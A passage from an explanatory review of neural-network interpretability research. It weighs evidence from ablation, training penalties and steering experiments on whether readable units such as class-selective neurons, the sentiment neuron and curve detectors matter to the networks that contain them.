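But duplication does not answer the objection for every selective unit. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and a 101-layer ResNet). For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity and by average activation over all images. Selectivity here is the difference between a unit's average activation for the class and its average activation for other images. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of possible classes.

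In all four networks, removing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active did the most harm. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer. Removing many other selective groups had little effect, even though a simple classifier could identify the class from their activity. In MobileNetV2, very active units mattered whether or not they were selective.

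That suggests why the original selectivity index predicts damage so badly. The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how strongly a unit fires. A unit that averages 0.01 for bookcases and zero for everything else gets the maximum score of 1, but with weights of ordinary size, removing it hardly changes the next layer's input. A unit that averages 10 for bookcases and 1 for everything else may matter far more, but it scores only 0.82.

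### Compensation in language models

In language models, an ablation can understate a component's contribution in another way. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its scores for the next word from the final total. Researchers can therefore measure how much a component's own output adds to a word's score, called its direct effect, and compare this with the change in the score when they ablate the component. The two should match if nothing else in the model changes.

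*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes ablating attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. Often a later attention layer then raised the score of the model's preferred word by more than before, and later layers that normally lowered that score lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the score. The model's weights were fixed, so the later layers had not relearned anything and their output changed only because their input did.

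Discussing the experiment by Morcos and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues wrote that measuring the total effect of an ablation is not enough without looking at what changes downstream. They added that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, which would reverse the usual reading that a small effect means an unimportant component. But the network only partly compensated for the ablated components, so ablation still gives some information about their importance.

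Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. In their example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its scores, which has little to do with other units replacing the head's contribution.

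A well-studied case is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", and the model normally scores it 2.57 higher than "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three heads mainly responsible changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

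Researchers disagree about what the other components were doing before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are usually already active and work against the part that the researcher removes. Suppose a unit adds 5 to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 2. A backup may add nothing until the unit is removed, and then add 3. Or a later unit may always subtract 3 in response to the first, and stop when the first is removed. In the second case, the first unit's net contribution was 2, and the ablation measured it correctly.

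A single deletion cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from opposition that was always present, so Ahmad and colleagues altered the signal by degrees. A backup should do nothing up to some point and then rise, whereas constant opposition should change in proportion to the signal. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed roughly linearly, and most of these were opposing components. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed roughly linearly.

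Their experiment also produced some of the best evidence that single units can matter a great deal. They picked out neurons whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, which is a kind of readable meaning. In each model, replacing the activity of just one or two of these neurons with its value for the opposite statement cut the model's margin by 53% to 57%. Others with equally readable labels did nothing in the intact model or pushed against the right answer, so a clear meaning did not guarantee that a neuron mattered or played the expected role.

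Compensation may also shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads in Pythia models of different sizes, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. When the removed heads had been adding 0.5 to the margin between the two names, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Part of the reason was that the small model already had much more opposition that could ease when the heads were removed. At least for this task, ablation measures a component's direct effect more accurately in a larger model.

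### What a null result shows

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily ablating a single unit can have almost no measurable effect. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, then took the five units the classifier weighted most heavily. Ablating any one of them changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, which is one answer in a test of 200. (A figure caption gives much larger losses for single units, but the text and the results table both give the small ones.) Ablating all five lowered accuracy by 2.0 points overall and by 8.3 points on questions about identifying objects, while ablating five random units made no difference. Two other models, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, lost at most one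 point when the researchers zeroed about half the units in a layer.

If ablating one unit changes nothing, the chosen measure does not depend on that unit for the chosen inputs while the rest of the network is intact. This is useful to an engineer who wants to remove the unit. But the unit may still take part in the computation, since it may have a duplicate or later layers may make up for its loss. Its loss may also harm only one class in 365, or only inputs that the test did not include.

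Researchers cannot always tell a backup from an irrelevant component by studying the intact network more closely. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and no effect when ablated alone. The two differ only after another component has been removed.

This claim can be tested, which matters because anyone could otherwise dismiss a null result by imagining a backup that nobody has found. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head before and after they had removed the three main ones, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a head that was not a backup in about 94% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing three other heads, whose loss did similar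 overall damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. This suggests that backups are specific to particular components, so a researcher who attributes a null result to redundancy can be asked to identify the backups.

By the same standard, the critics' best evidence comes from removing groups of units. Hayne and colleagues removed a whole group of selective units, including any duplicates within it, and the network still recognised the class. Only units outside the group could have been serving the same function.

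## Networks trained to have fewer class-selective units

In all these experiments, researchers deleted units from trained networks, whose later layers had already been fitted to those units' signals. The damage therefore shows how a trained network performs after a sudden loss, but not whether it had to learn selective units or whether they helped. Leavitt and Morcos gave up single-unit ablation for this reason, and because a property that several units share can look unimportant when only one of them is missing. Instead, they changed how selective a network's units became during training and measured how well the network classified new images.

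### Selectivity in the training objective

Training reduces the loss, so anything that a researcher adds to the loss will influence what the network learns. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for a classifier, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average of the selectivity index used in the original deletion study. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that later layers didn't dominate just because they have more units. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

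When the coefficient $\alpha$ is zero, training is ordinary. A negative $\alpha$ adds selectivity to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down, while a positive $\alpha$ subtracts it from the loss, so training pushes it up. The further $\alpha$ is from zero, the larger the drop in accuracy that a given change in selectivity can offset. For example, if $\alpha$ is −1 and the average selectivity is 0.35, the extra term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, which would offset a relative drop of about 12% in the probability that the network gives to the right class.

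Reducing class selectivity during training should lower a network's accuracy if the network needs selective units to represent classes well, raise accuracy if those units impair performance, and leave accuracy unchanged if they are a by-product of training.

### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

Leavitt and Morcos trained three convolutional networks, with 20 copies for each setting of $\alpha$. One of the networks classified images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

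| Network | Images | Cut in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | up 2.0 points |
| 18-layer ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | none detectable |
| 20-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| 20-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | down about 2 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | down 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | down about 1 point |

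On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy started to suffer only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that selective units were harmful, because a penalty can also improve accuracy on new images by stopping a network from fitting its training images too closely.

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In the 18-layer ResNet, even the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested lowered it significantly, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was down to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for the drop. In the 20-layer ResNet, a strong reward for selectivity left many units stuck at zero for every image, but accuracy hardly improved when a different activation function got all of them responding again. The units also hadn't become selective simply by no longer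 responding to nearly every image, because most still responded to over 80% of images when accuracy had already dropped by 5%.

So the networks could lose much of their class selectivity without performing worse, but raising it even slightly above its usual level hurt performance. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. But the harm from raising it is less surprising than they made it sound, because rewarding class selectivity in every layer discourages units from detecting edges and textures, which are useful because many classes share them.

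The effect also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy improved on Tiny ImageNet and barely changed on CIFAR-10. The same penalty in the last three layers raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-10. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

The effect of reducing selectivity also depends on the test images. A popular account of the work from Meta AI (2020), where both researchers worked, reports that networks with less selectivity were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

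### Whether the selectivity had moved

A network could avoid the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading that selectivity over several units. Suppose unit A has an average activation of 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and unit B has 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. With only these two classes, each unit has a selectivity index of 0.2. But the combination 3A − 2B gives 5 for cats and 0 for dogs, so its index is 1. The penalty applies only to single units, so it would not take the combination's selectivity into account. Feature visualisation could still make a picture for the combination, because it can make one for any direction.

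Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty on class selectivity had only remixed the units linearly. The first used canonical correlation analysis, a method of comparing two sets of activations that is unaffected by any reversible linear mixing of the units. If the penalty had only remixed them, low-selectivity networks should have differed from ordinary networks no more than from one another. They differed more from ordinary networks at every penalty strength on CIFAR-10 and at all but the weakest on Tiny ImageNet.

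For the second check, they searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest average selectivity. This upper limit fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had lost selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single ones. But it was always higher than the selectivity of the units themselves, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with the penalty. Class-selective directions therefore remained near the output even though the penalty had removed class-selective units there. This makes sense because the output layer calculates each class's score from a weighted combination of the activations it receives. Visualising directions in those layers might still have revealed class detectors in a network with hardly any class-selective units.

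### Not needed by some network, not used by this one

Meta AI concluded from these results that if researchers can train networks to recognise cats perfectly well without cat neurons, they shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on those neurons. Cat neurons might be a by-product, like a car's exhaust, rather than what lets a network recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network can be just as accurate without class-selective units. The argument that these units are unimportant needs a different claim, that a particular network doesn't use the selective units it has, meaning that changing their activity would leave its output the same. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as the fact that an electric car runs without pistons doesn't mean that the pistons in a petrol car are idle.

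A network can depend on a class-selective unit even if another network does the same task without one. In the cat and dog example above, suppose one network has a unit that fires only for cats, while another has units A and B and calculates 3A − 2B in its next layer. Both recognise cats equally well, so the task doesn't require a cat unit. But if the first network reports a cat only when its cat unit fires, setting that unit to zero stops it from reporting cats.

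The training experiments rule out the general theory that accurate image classifiers must work through units that each detect a class. They also give some reason to doubt that selective units matter, because a network that learns more selectivity than it needs may have selective units that do nothing. Finding out whether a particular network has such units requires intervening on its units.

A second gap between these results and feature visualisation is that Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity for classes, and a readable unit, such as an edge detector, can score low on that. They also confirmed that the penalty lowered another measure of selectivity, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class. This is closer to what a person sees when looking through those images, but a unit that detects stripes could still score low, because photographs from ten different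 classes may all contain stripes.

### Selective units during training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, asked why networks learn class-selective units if the units are unnecessary. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they studied how the units' role changes as a network learns. They trained ten copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Between its first few operations and its output, this network has four successive stages of several layers each.

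Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages within about the first fifth of the first epoch. In the first three stages, it then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off. It stayed high in the last stage.

Ranadive and colleagues then deleted units from the network at different training epochs, either starting with the most selective units or in random order. They rescaled accuracy to compare a half-trained network with a finished one. In the network's first and third stages, deleting selective units did more damage early in training than later. The trend was less clear in the second stage. Random deletions did about the same damage throughout training.

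Selective units mattered more early in training than they did later, but still less than the average unit. In the first three stages, deleting random units did more damage than deleting selective ones at every epoch.

The team also applied the selectivity penalty at high strength ($\alpha = -20$) to only the network's first three stages. Applying it from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate. Waiting just one epoch avoided most of that loss, and a network penalised from epoch 5 did almost as well as an ordinary one. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are vestigial, left over from a brief period when they helped it learn.

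Early in training, the network's first and last stages represented images in much the same way. This suggested to Ranadive and colleagues that the network was still close to linear, with its layers doing little more than passing signals along. They speculate that class-selective units helped because later layers could then rely on crude class detectors in earlier ones.

However, their claim that early selectivity is essential is too strong. A network penalised from the start didn't catch up within 60 epochs if the penalty stayed on. But when the team lifted the penalty after the first four epochs, the network had recovered its accuracy by around epoch 20, so missing the early surge in selectivity only delayed learning.

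The strength of the penalty is another reason for caution. At $\alpha = -1$, applying it from the start made little difference. At $\alpha = -20$, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, while a network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9. So at the very start of training, suppressing selectivity may have been able to reduce the loss as much as learning to classify images, which could disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to what selective units do. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs was also harmful, so perhaps any strong interference at that point is harmful.

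The success of the late penalty is again evidence that a network can do without selective units, but it doesn't show that those units were unused by epoch 5. The network kept training with the penalty in place and could have moved their function to other units.

The better evidence comes from deleting units in the finished network, with no further training. In the first three stages, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing the same number at random. The team removed many units together, so duplicates within the selective group couldn't hide their importance. Together with the history of these units, this is the clearest evidence that a unit can have an obvious meaning but play little role in the finished network. Even an accurate picture of such a unit would mislead a researcher who assumed the classifier relied on that unit.

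The effect was small but not zero, and the result describes selective units as a group. The measure was accuracy over all 1,000 classes, which can hide a large loss in a few of them, as it did with the bed unit. The selective units may also have been weakly active, which would explain the small effect regardless of their history in training. Hayne and colleagues found that the damage depends heavily on how active the units are.

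The last stage was an exception, because removing selective units there did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues expected this, since these layers supply the class information for the final decision. They never penalised selectivity in this stage, partly so that they could use a strong penalty elsewhere without destroying the network's accuracy. So a detector for a single class is more likely to help the network recognise that class if it is near the output, while one in an early or middle layer may be a leftover that the network doesn't need.

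### Selectivity in larger models

These networks are small by current standards, and the results could differ in larger ones. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. They gave two models the same inputs and paired neurons across the models if each was the other's closest match, measured by the correlation between their activations.

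Larger models had more of these shared neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total, roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by about 60%.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective or became less selective. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by whether a neuron's outgoing weights favoured a few words in the vocabulary. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. Neither method measures preference for an image class. To check GPT-5.4's judgements, they had it predict which five of ten new images would activate a neuron, and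 it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They treat all these measures as proxies.

One shared neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters fired for JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity alone to identify the JavaScript functions in a collection covering six programming languages, with almost perfect accuracy. Another neuron in the same layer, with no match in the other model, also looked like a JavaScript detector based on the texts that activated it most. However, it fired for web code in general and identified JavaScript functions little better than chance. The comparison supports the argument from misreading, at least for the second neuron, but does not show whether the model depends on either neuron.

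Their theory of the trend does make a claim about importance. It treats a model as sharing out a limited supply of clean neurons among features:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

Here $r$ ranks the features from most to least useful, $w_r$ is how much feature $r$ helps to reduce the loss, and $s_r$ is how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. If usefulness falls with rank as $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1, the best allocation is

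$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. With a cutoff of 100 and $\beta = 1.5$, the 25th feature gets a score of 7 and the 100th gets nothing. The cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1.5$ the number of clean neurons grows as $N^{0.67}$, which is within the range that Dravid and colleagues measured.

If the theory is right, the features that help a model most would have the clearest neurons, contrary to the argument from unimportance. But this link comes from the assumption that training allocates neurons in the best possible way, and counting shared neurons doesn't test that assumption.

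Dravid and colleagues tested importance directly in one small language model, Pythia-160M. They set 2,672 shared neurons to zero, about 7% of the neurons they were studying, and the model became much worse at predicting text. Removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers did far less damage. This is evidence that a group of relatively readable neurons can matter more than the rest. However, the team chose these neurons because they recurred across models, and a neuron might recur because it does something every model needs, whether or not its meaning is clear. They also ran the ablation at only one model size, so the result doesn't establish whether models depend more on their selective neurons as they grow.

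## The sentiment neuron in a language model

The best-known readable neuron in a language model predates all of these models. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The training data didn't label reviews as good or bad, yet one neuron separated the two almost as well as all the network's neurons together. *Zoom In* cites a study of this neuron for the argument from misreading, but that study is mostly about whether the neuron matters to the network.

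### A classifier that needed few units

The network was a recurrent network with a single layer of 4,096 units. It read text one character at a time and carried a list of numbers, called its state, from each character to the next. Because it predicted the next character from this state, training favoured a state that kept whatever helped with prediction. A review's tone probably helped a great deal, because it affects which words come next.

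To find out what the state contained, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained network and recorded the units' values at the end of each review. They then trained a separate classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from a weighted sum of those values. It was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, beating the previous record of 90.2%. They penalised the classifier for the total size of its weights, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the team to the sentiment neuron.

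Radford and colleagues tested the neuron by itself on full-length film reviews from IMDB. Its values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple cut-off between them labelled 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that the neuron held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

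The neuron's value changes as the network processes a review. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply. In an example from OpenAI, a sentence ends with "got lost in the film". The value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

A later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), reports that a second network also had a sentiment neuron, which reached 92.42% on IMDB. But such a neuron does not always appear. *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (Denk, 2018) reports none in networks trained on 200,000 reviews, though one emerged with 20 million. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) describes a sentiment signal spread over 161 of the 4,096 units in a network of the same type trained on music.

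### Fixing the neuron while the network writes

The network can also write reviews by repeatedly predicting the next character and adding it to the text. Radford and colleagues held the neuron at +1 or −1, the ends of its range, while the network wrote. The network produced praise at +1, such as "Best hammock ever!", and complaints at −1, including one about a package that arrived blank. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, and one began "Great little item". The researchers thought this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

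This was an intervention on the network itself, like forcing the door units to be active in the image generator. It is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on the neuron. But Radford and colleagues printed only a few samples and didn't measure how often the method worked.

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured how fixing the sentiment neuron affects the text a network of the same design writes. The network wrote 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews. A separate classifier then judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original. Fixing the neuron to match the original's sentiment raised the share of matching reviews from 63.2% to 70.7% for Amazon. For Yelp, the share went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin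 of error.

The original reviews already set a tone, which left less for the neuron to add. The network also tended to drift off the subject, turning a review of a shirt into one of a restaurant. Even allowing for this, the results are much weaker than the printed samples suggest. In this experiment, the neuron was at most one of several influences on sentiment, rather than the "direct dial" OpenAI had called it.

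### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the original network and trained new classifiers on its state. For each of four collections of reviews, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all the units except the sentiment neuron and one on the neuron alone. These were the accuracies:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
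|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving the neuron out made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest point out that accuracy on the Stanford data rose by 0.11 points, but that is only about two reviews in a test set of fewer than 2,000. Removing a different neuron, which did barely better than guessing on its own, raised accuracy to 92.15%. Differences this small are weak evidence about any particular neuron.

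The neuron alone did nearly as well as the full set of neurons on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, but it was about three percentage points less accurate on the other three datasets. On the Stanford data, that means about 39% more mistakes.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 neurons chosen at random. Most of them beat the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of their results. In another test, they removed neurons in order of their weight in the full classifier, largest first. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment neuron alone only when about 100 neurons were left, so even those with the smallest weights contained a good deal of information about sentiment.

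These results refute the idea that the network stores sentiment in only one place, although a single neuron that nearly matches 4,096 is still remarkable, and it is not surprising that 100 neurons can beat one. The original comparison couldn't have established that sentiment is stored in only one place. It showed that the other units add little once a classifier has the sentiment neuron, which would also be true if they held much the same information.

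### Adding one word to the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether a classifier trained on the network's final state reflects the sentiment of a whole review. They added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, and then did the same with "Terrible". On the Stanford data, adding "Wonderful" cut accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing, while adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference to accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words cut it to between 50% and 53%.

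The added words had little effect on a classifier that used each unit's average value over the whole review. On the Stanford data, its accuracy stayed at about 89% with either word, although it was less accurate than the classifier that used the final state when neither word was added.

This test examines what the units respond to. Their final state depends heavily on the last few words of the review, so it shouldn't be read as a summary of the whole review's sentiment. That makes sense in a network trained to predict the next character, for which the current tone may be more useful than the overall sentiment. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as tracking "local sentiment". However, the classifiers in this test used all 4,096 units, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the sentiment neuron in particular.

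### Information that is available and information that is used

Information is available in a unit if some classifier can recover it from the unit's value. The network uses the information if changing that value changes the network's output accordingly.

Suppose a language model has two units, A and B. Both are +1 after a favourable review and −1 after an unfavourable one. The model picks its next word using the score 3A + 0B, choosing "great" if the score is positive and "awful" if it is negative. Tests on the two units would give these results:

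| Test | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier given only this unit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a classifier retrained without this unit | 100% | 100% |
| Next word after a favourable review if this unit is set to −1 | "awful" | "great" |

The classifiers can't distinguish unit A from unit B, although the model relies only on A. If A is removed, a retrained classifier uses B instead. The model can't do this because its weights are fixed.

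Donnelly and Roegiest retrained their classifier after each deletion, so they showed that sentiment is available from other neurons. They never tested the language model's predictions with the sentiment neuron removed, so they did not show that the model ignores it. The neuron's 92.30% accuracy on IMDB, by itself, also shows only that the information is available. The evidence that the network uses the neuron comes from fixing its value while the network generates text.

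Holding a neuron at an extreme value shows that it can influence the text, but not how much the network relies on it when its value varies normally. To measure that reliance, a researcher could ablate the neuron in the language model, without retraining anything, and see how much worse the model predicts real reviews, but neither team reported doing so.

Researchers have run this kind of test on other units in recurrent language models. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports ablations in 20 networks trained on Italian, each with 1,300 units. The networks had to make a word agree in gender with the right noun when another noun of the opposite gender was present. Removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy, and removing three brought it close to chance. This shows that a recurrent language model can depend heavily on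 a handful of units. It doesn't show that readable units matter more than others, because the researchers chose these units based on how much damage removing them did.

### Ablating grammatical neurons in translation models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues tested both whether information could be read from the neurons of translation networks and whether the networks used it. They trained a classifier to identify each word's part of speech from about 2,000 neurons, then ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier. Some had fairly clear meanings. One responded most to the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words, and another responded to negations such as "no" and "nothing".

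The classifier for English was right 93.5% of the time with all the neurons. When Dalvi and colleagues silenced all but the lowest-ranked 10% without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell to 15.8%. When they retrained it on that same 10%, accuracy reached 80.6%. The information had been available in those neurons, but the original classifier had hardly used it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats ablation with retraining as a test of whether neurons are needed to learn something, and ablation without retraining as a test of whether they are needed to use it.

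Dalvi and colleagues also ablated neurons in the translation network itself. They ranked the neurons by how closely each one's activity matched that of some neuron in a separately trained network, much as Dravid and colleagues later did to find Rosetta neurons. Removing the 50 neurons with the closest matches lowered the network's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the 50 with the weakest matches lowered it by only 0.5.

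Ablating neurons in order of their importance for part of speech, or for categories of meaning, did more damage than ablating the neurons with the weakest matches and less than ablating those with the closest. This is only modest evidence against the claim that neurons with clear meanings are unimportant, because the neurons with the weakest matches were an especially unimportant group, not a random sample. The best neurons for reading off grammar were not the ones that translation depended on most, although the two rankings shared some neurons, including several that track a word's position in the sentence.

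Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested the same ranking method and two others in the multilingual transformer M-BERT. The ranking that generally chose the most useful small sets of neurons for classifiers was not the best at finding neurons that affected the model's output. They concluded that the information available in a model's neurons overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same.

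Their experiment also shows that the effect of changing neurons depends heavily on how they are changed. M-BERT represents each word in a layer with 768 neurons, and in an early layer Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of them to zero without affecting the output. In a test on Spanish gender, zeroing 50 selected neurons produced errors in 1% of predictions. Shifting the same 50 towards their typical values for the other gender produced errors in 49%, and in 37% the model gave the right word in the wrong gender.

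So a model can use neurons even when ablating them does almost nothing, which is another reason, besides redundancy, to be cautious about null results. But the shifts were large, up to eight times the average difference between the genders for the top-ranked neuron. Shifts that large may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, and so may holding the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1.

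### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

In transformers, researchers have looked for sentiment in directions instead of single neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a sentiment direction using simple made-up film reviews. They removed it at every word and in every layer of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, then tested the model on real reviews from the Stanford data that it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The test used the model's own answers, without a separate classifier, so it is direct evidence that the model uses the direction.

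Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, about half of the total drop, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma. The sentiment neuron's large changes at the ends of sentences may have been an earlier example of such summaries.

Tigges and colleagues also compared ways of finding the sentiment direction in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced a review's value along each direction with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. A direction trained to change the output flipped 53.5% of answers on the Stanford data. One taken from a classifier's weights flipped 16.8%, one found by sorting activations into two clusters flipped 14.8%, and a random direction flipped 0.6%. The directions that best separated positive from negative text therefore affected the output, but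 much less than the one trained to change it.

Newer models give similar results. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion lowered sentiment accuracy by 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activity along a raw emotion direction shifted its judgements of sentiment less than the most effective of 50 random directions did, but a cleaned-up version of the direction shifted them more than any of the 50.

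## Curve detectors in the InceptionV1 image classifier

Olah's team at OpenAI studied a small family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. They gathered much more evidence than the classifier and few printed samples that first supported the case for the sentiment neuron, and their work is the fullest reply to the critics from the defenders of feature visualisation. *Zoom In* presents the evidence as seven arguments. The detailed checks took months, though the team had expected them to take a week.

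### Why curves

Researchers broadly agree that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Olah and colleagues chose to study curve detectors because they fall between these two cases. Curve detectors were also convenient because artificial curves are easy to draw and vary, and because the units are in an early layer, mixed3b, so the team could trace their connections back to the pixels. The team hoped the evidence would persuade sceptics, or at least show exactly where the two sides disagreed.

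The family has ten units. Each responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour or if short lines stick out from it at right angles. InceptionV1 was trained only to name what was in a photograph, which did not directly require such units. But the team found similar ones in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet.

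Curve detectors are a modest test case, so good evidence about them is only weak evidence about ear and face detectors, which sceptics doubt most.

### The seven arguments

| Argument | Evidence | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised for the unit contain curves | What drives the unit |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that make the unit fire strongly contain curves | What drives the unit |
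| Synthetic examples | The unit fires for drawn curves near its own orientation | What drives the unit |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops firing and the next one starts | What drives the unit |
| Feature implementation | The weights leading into the unit form a method for detecting curves | What drives the unit |
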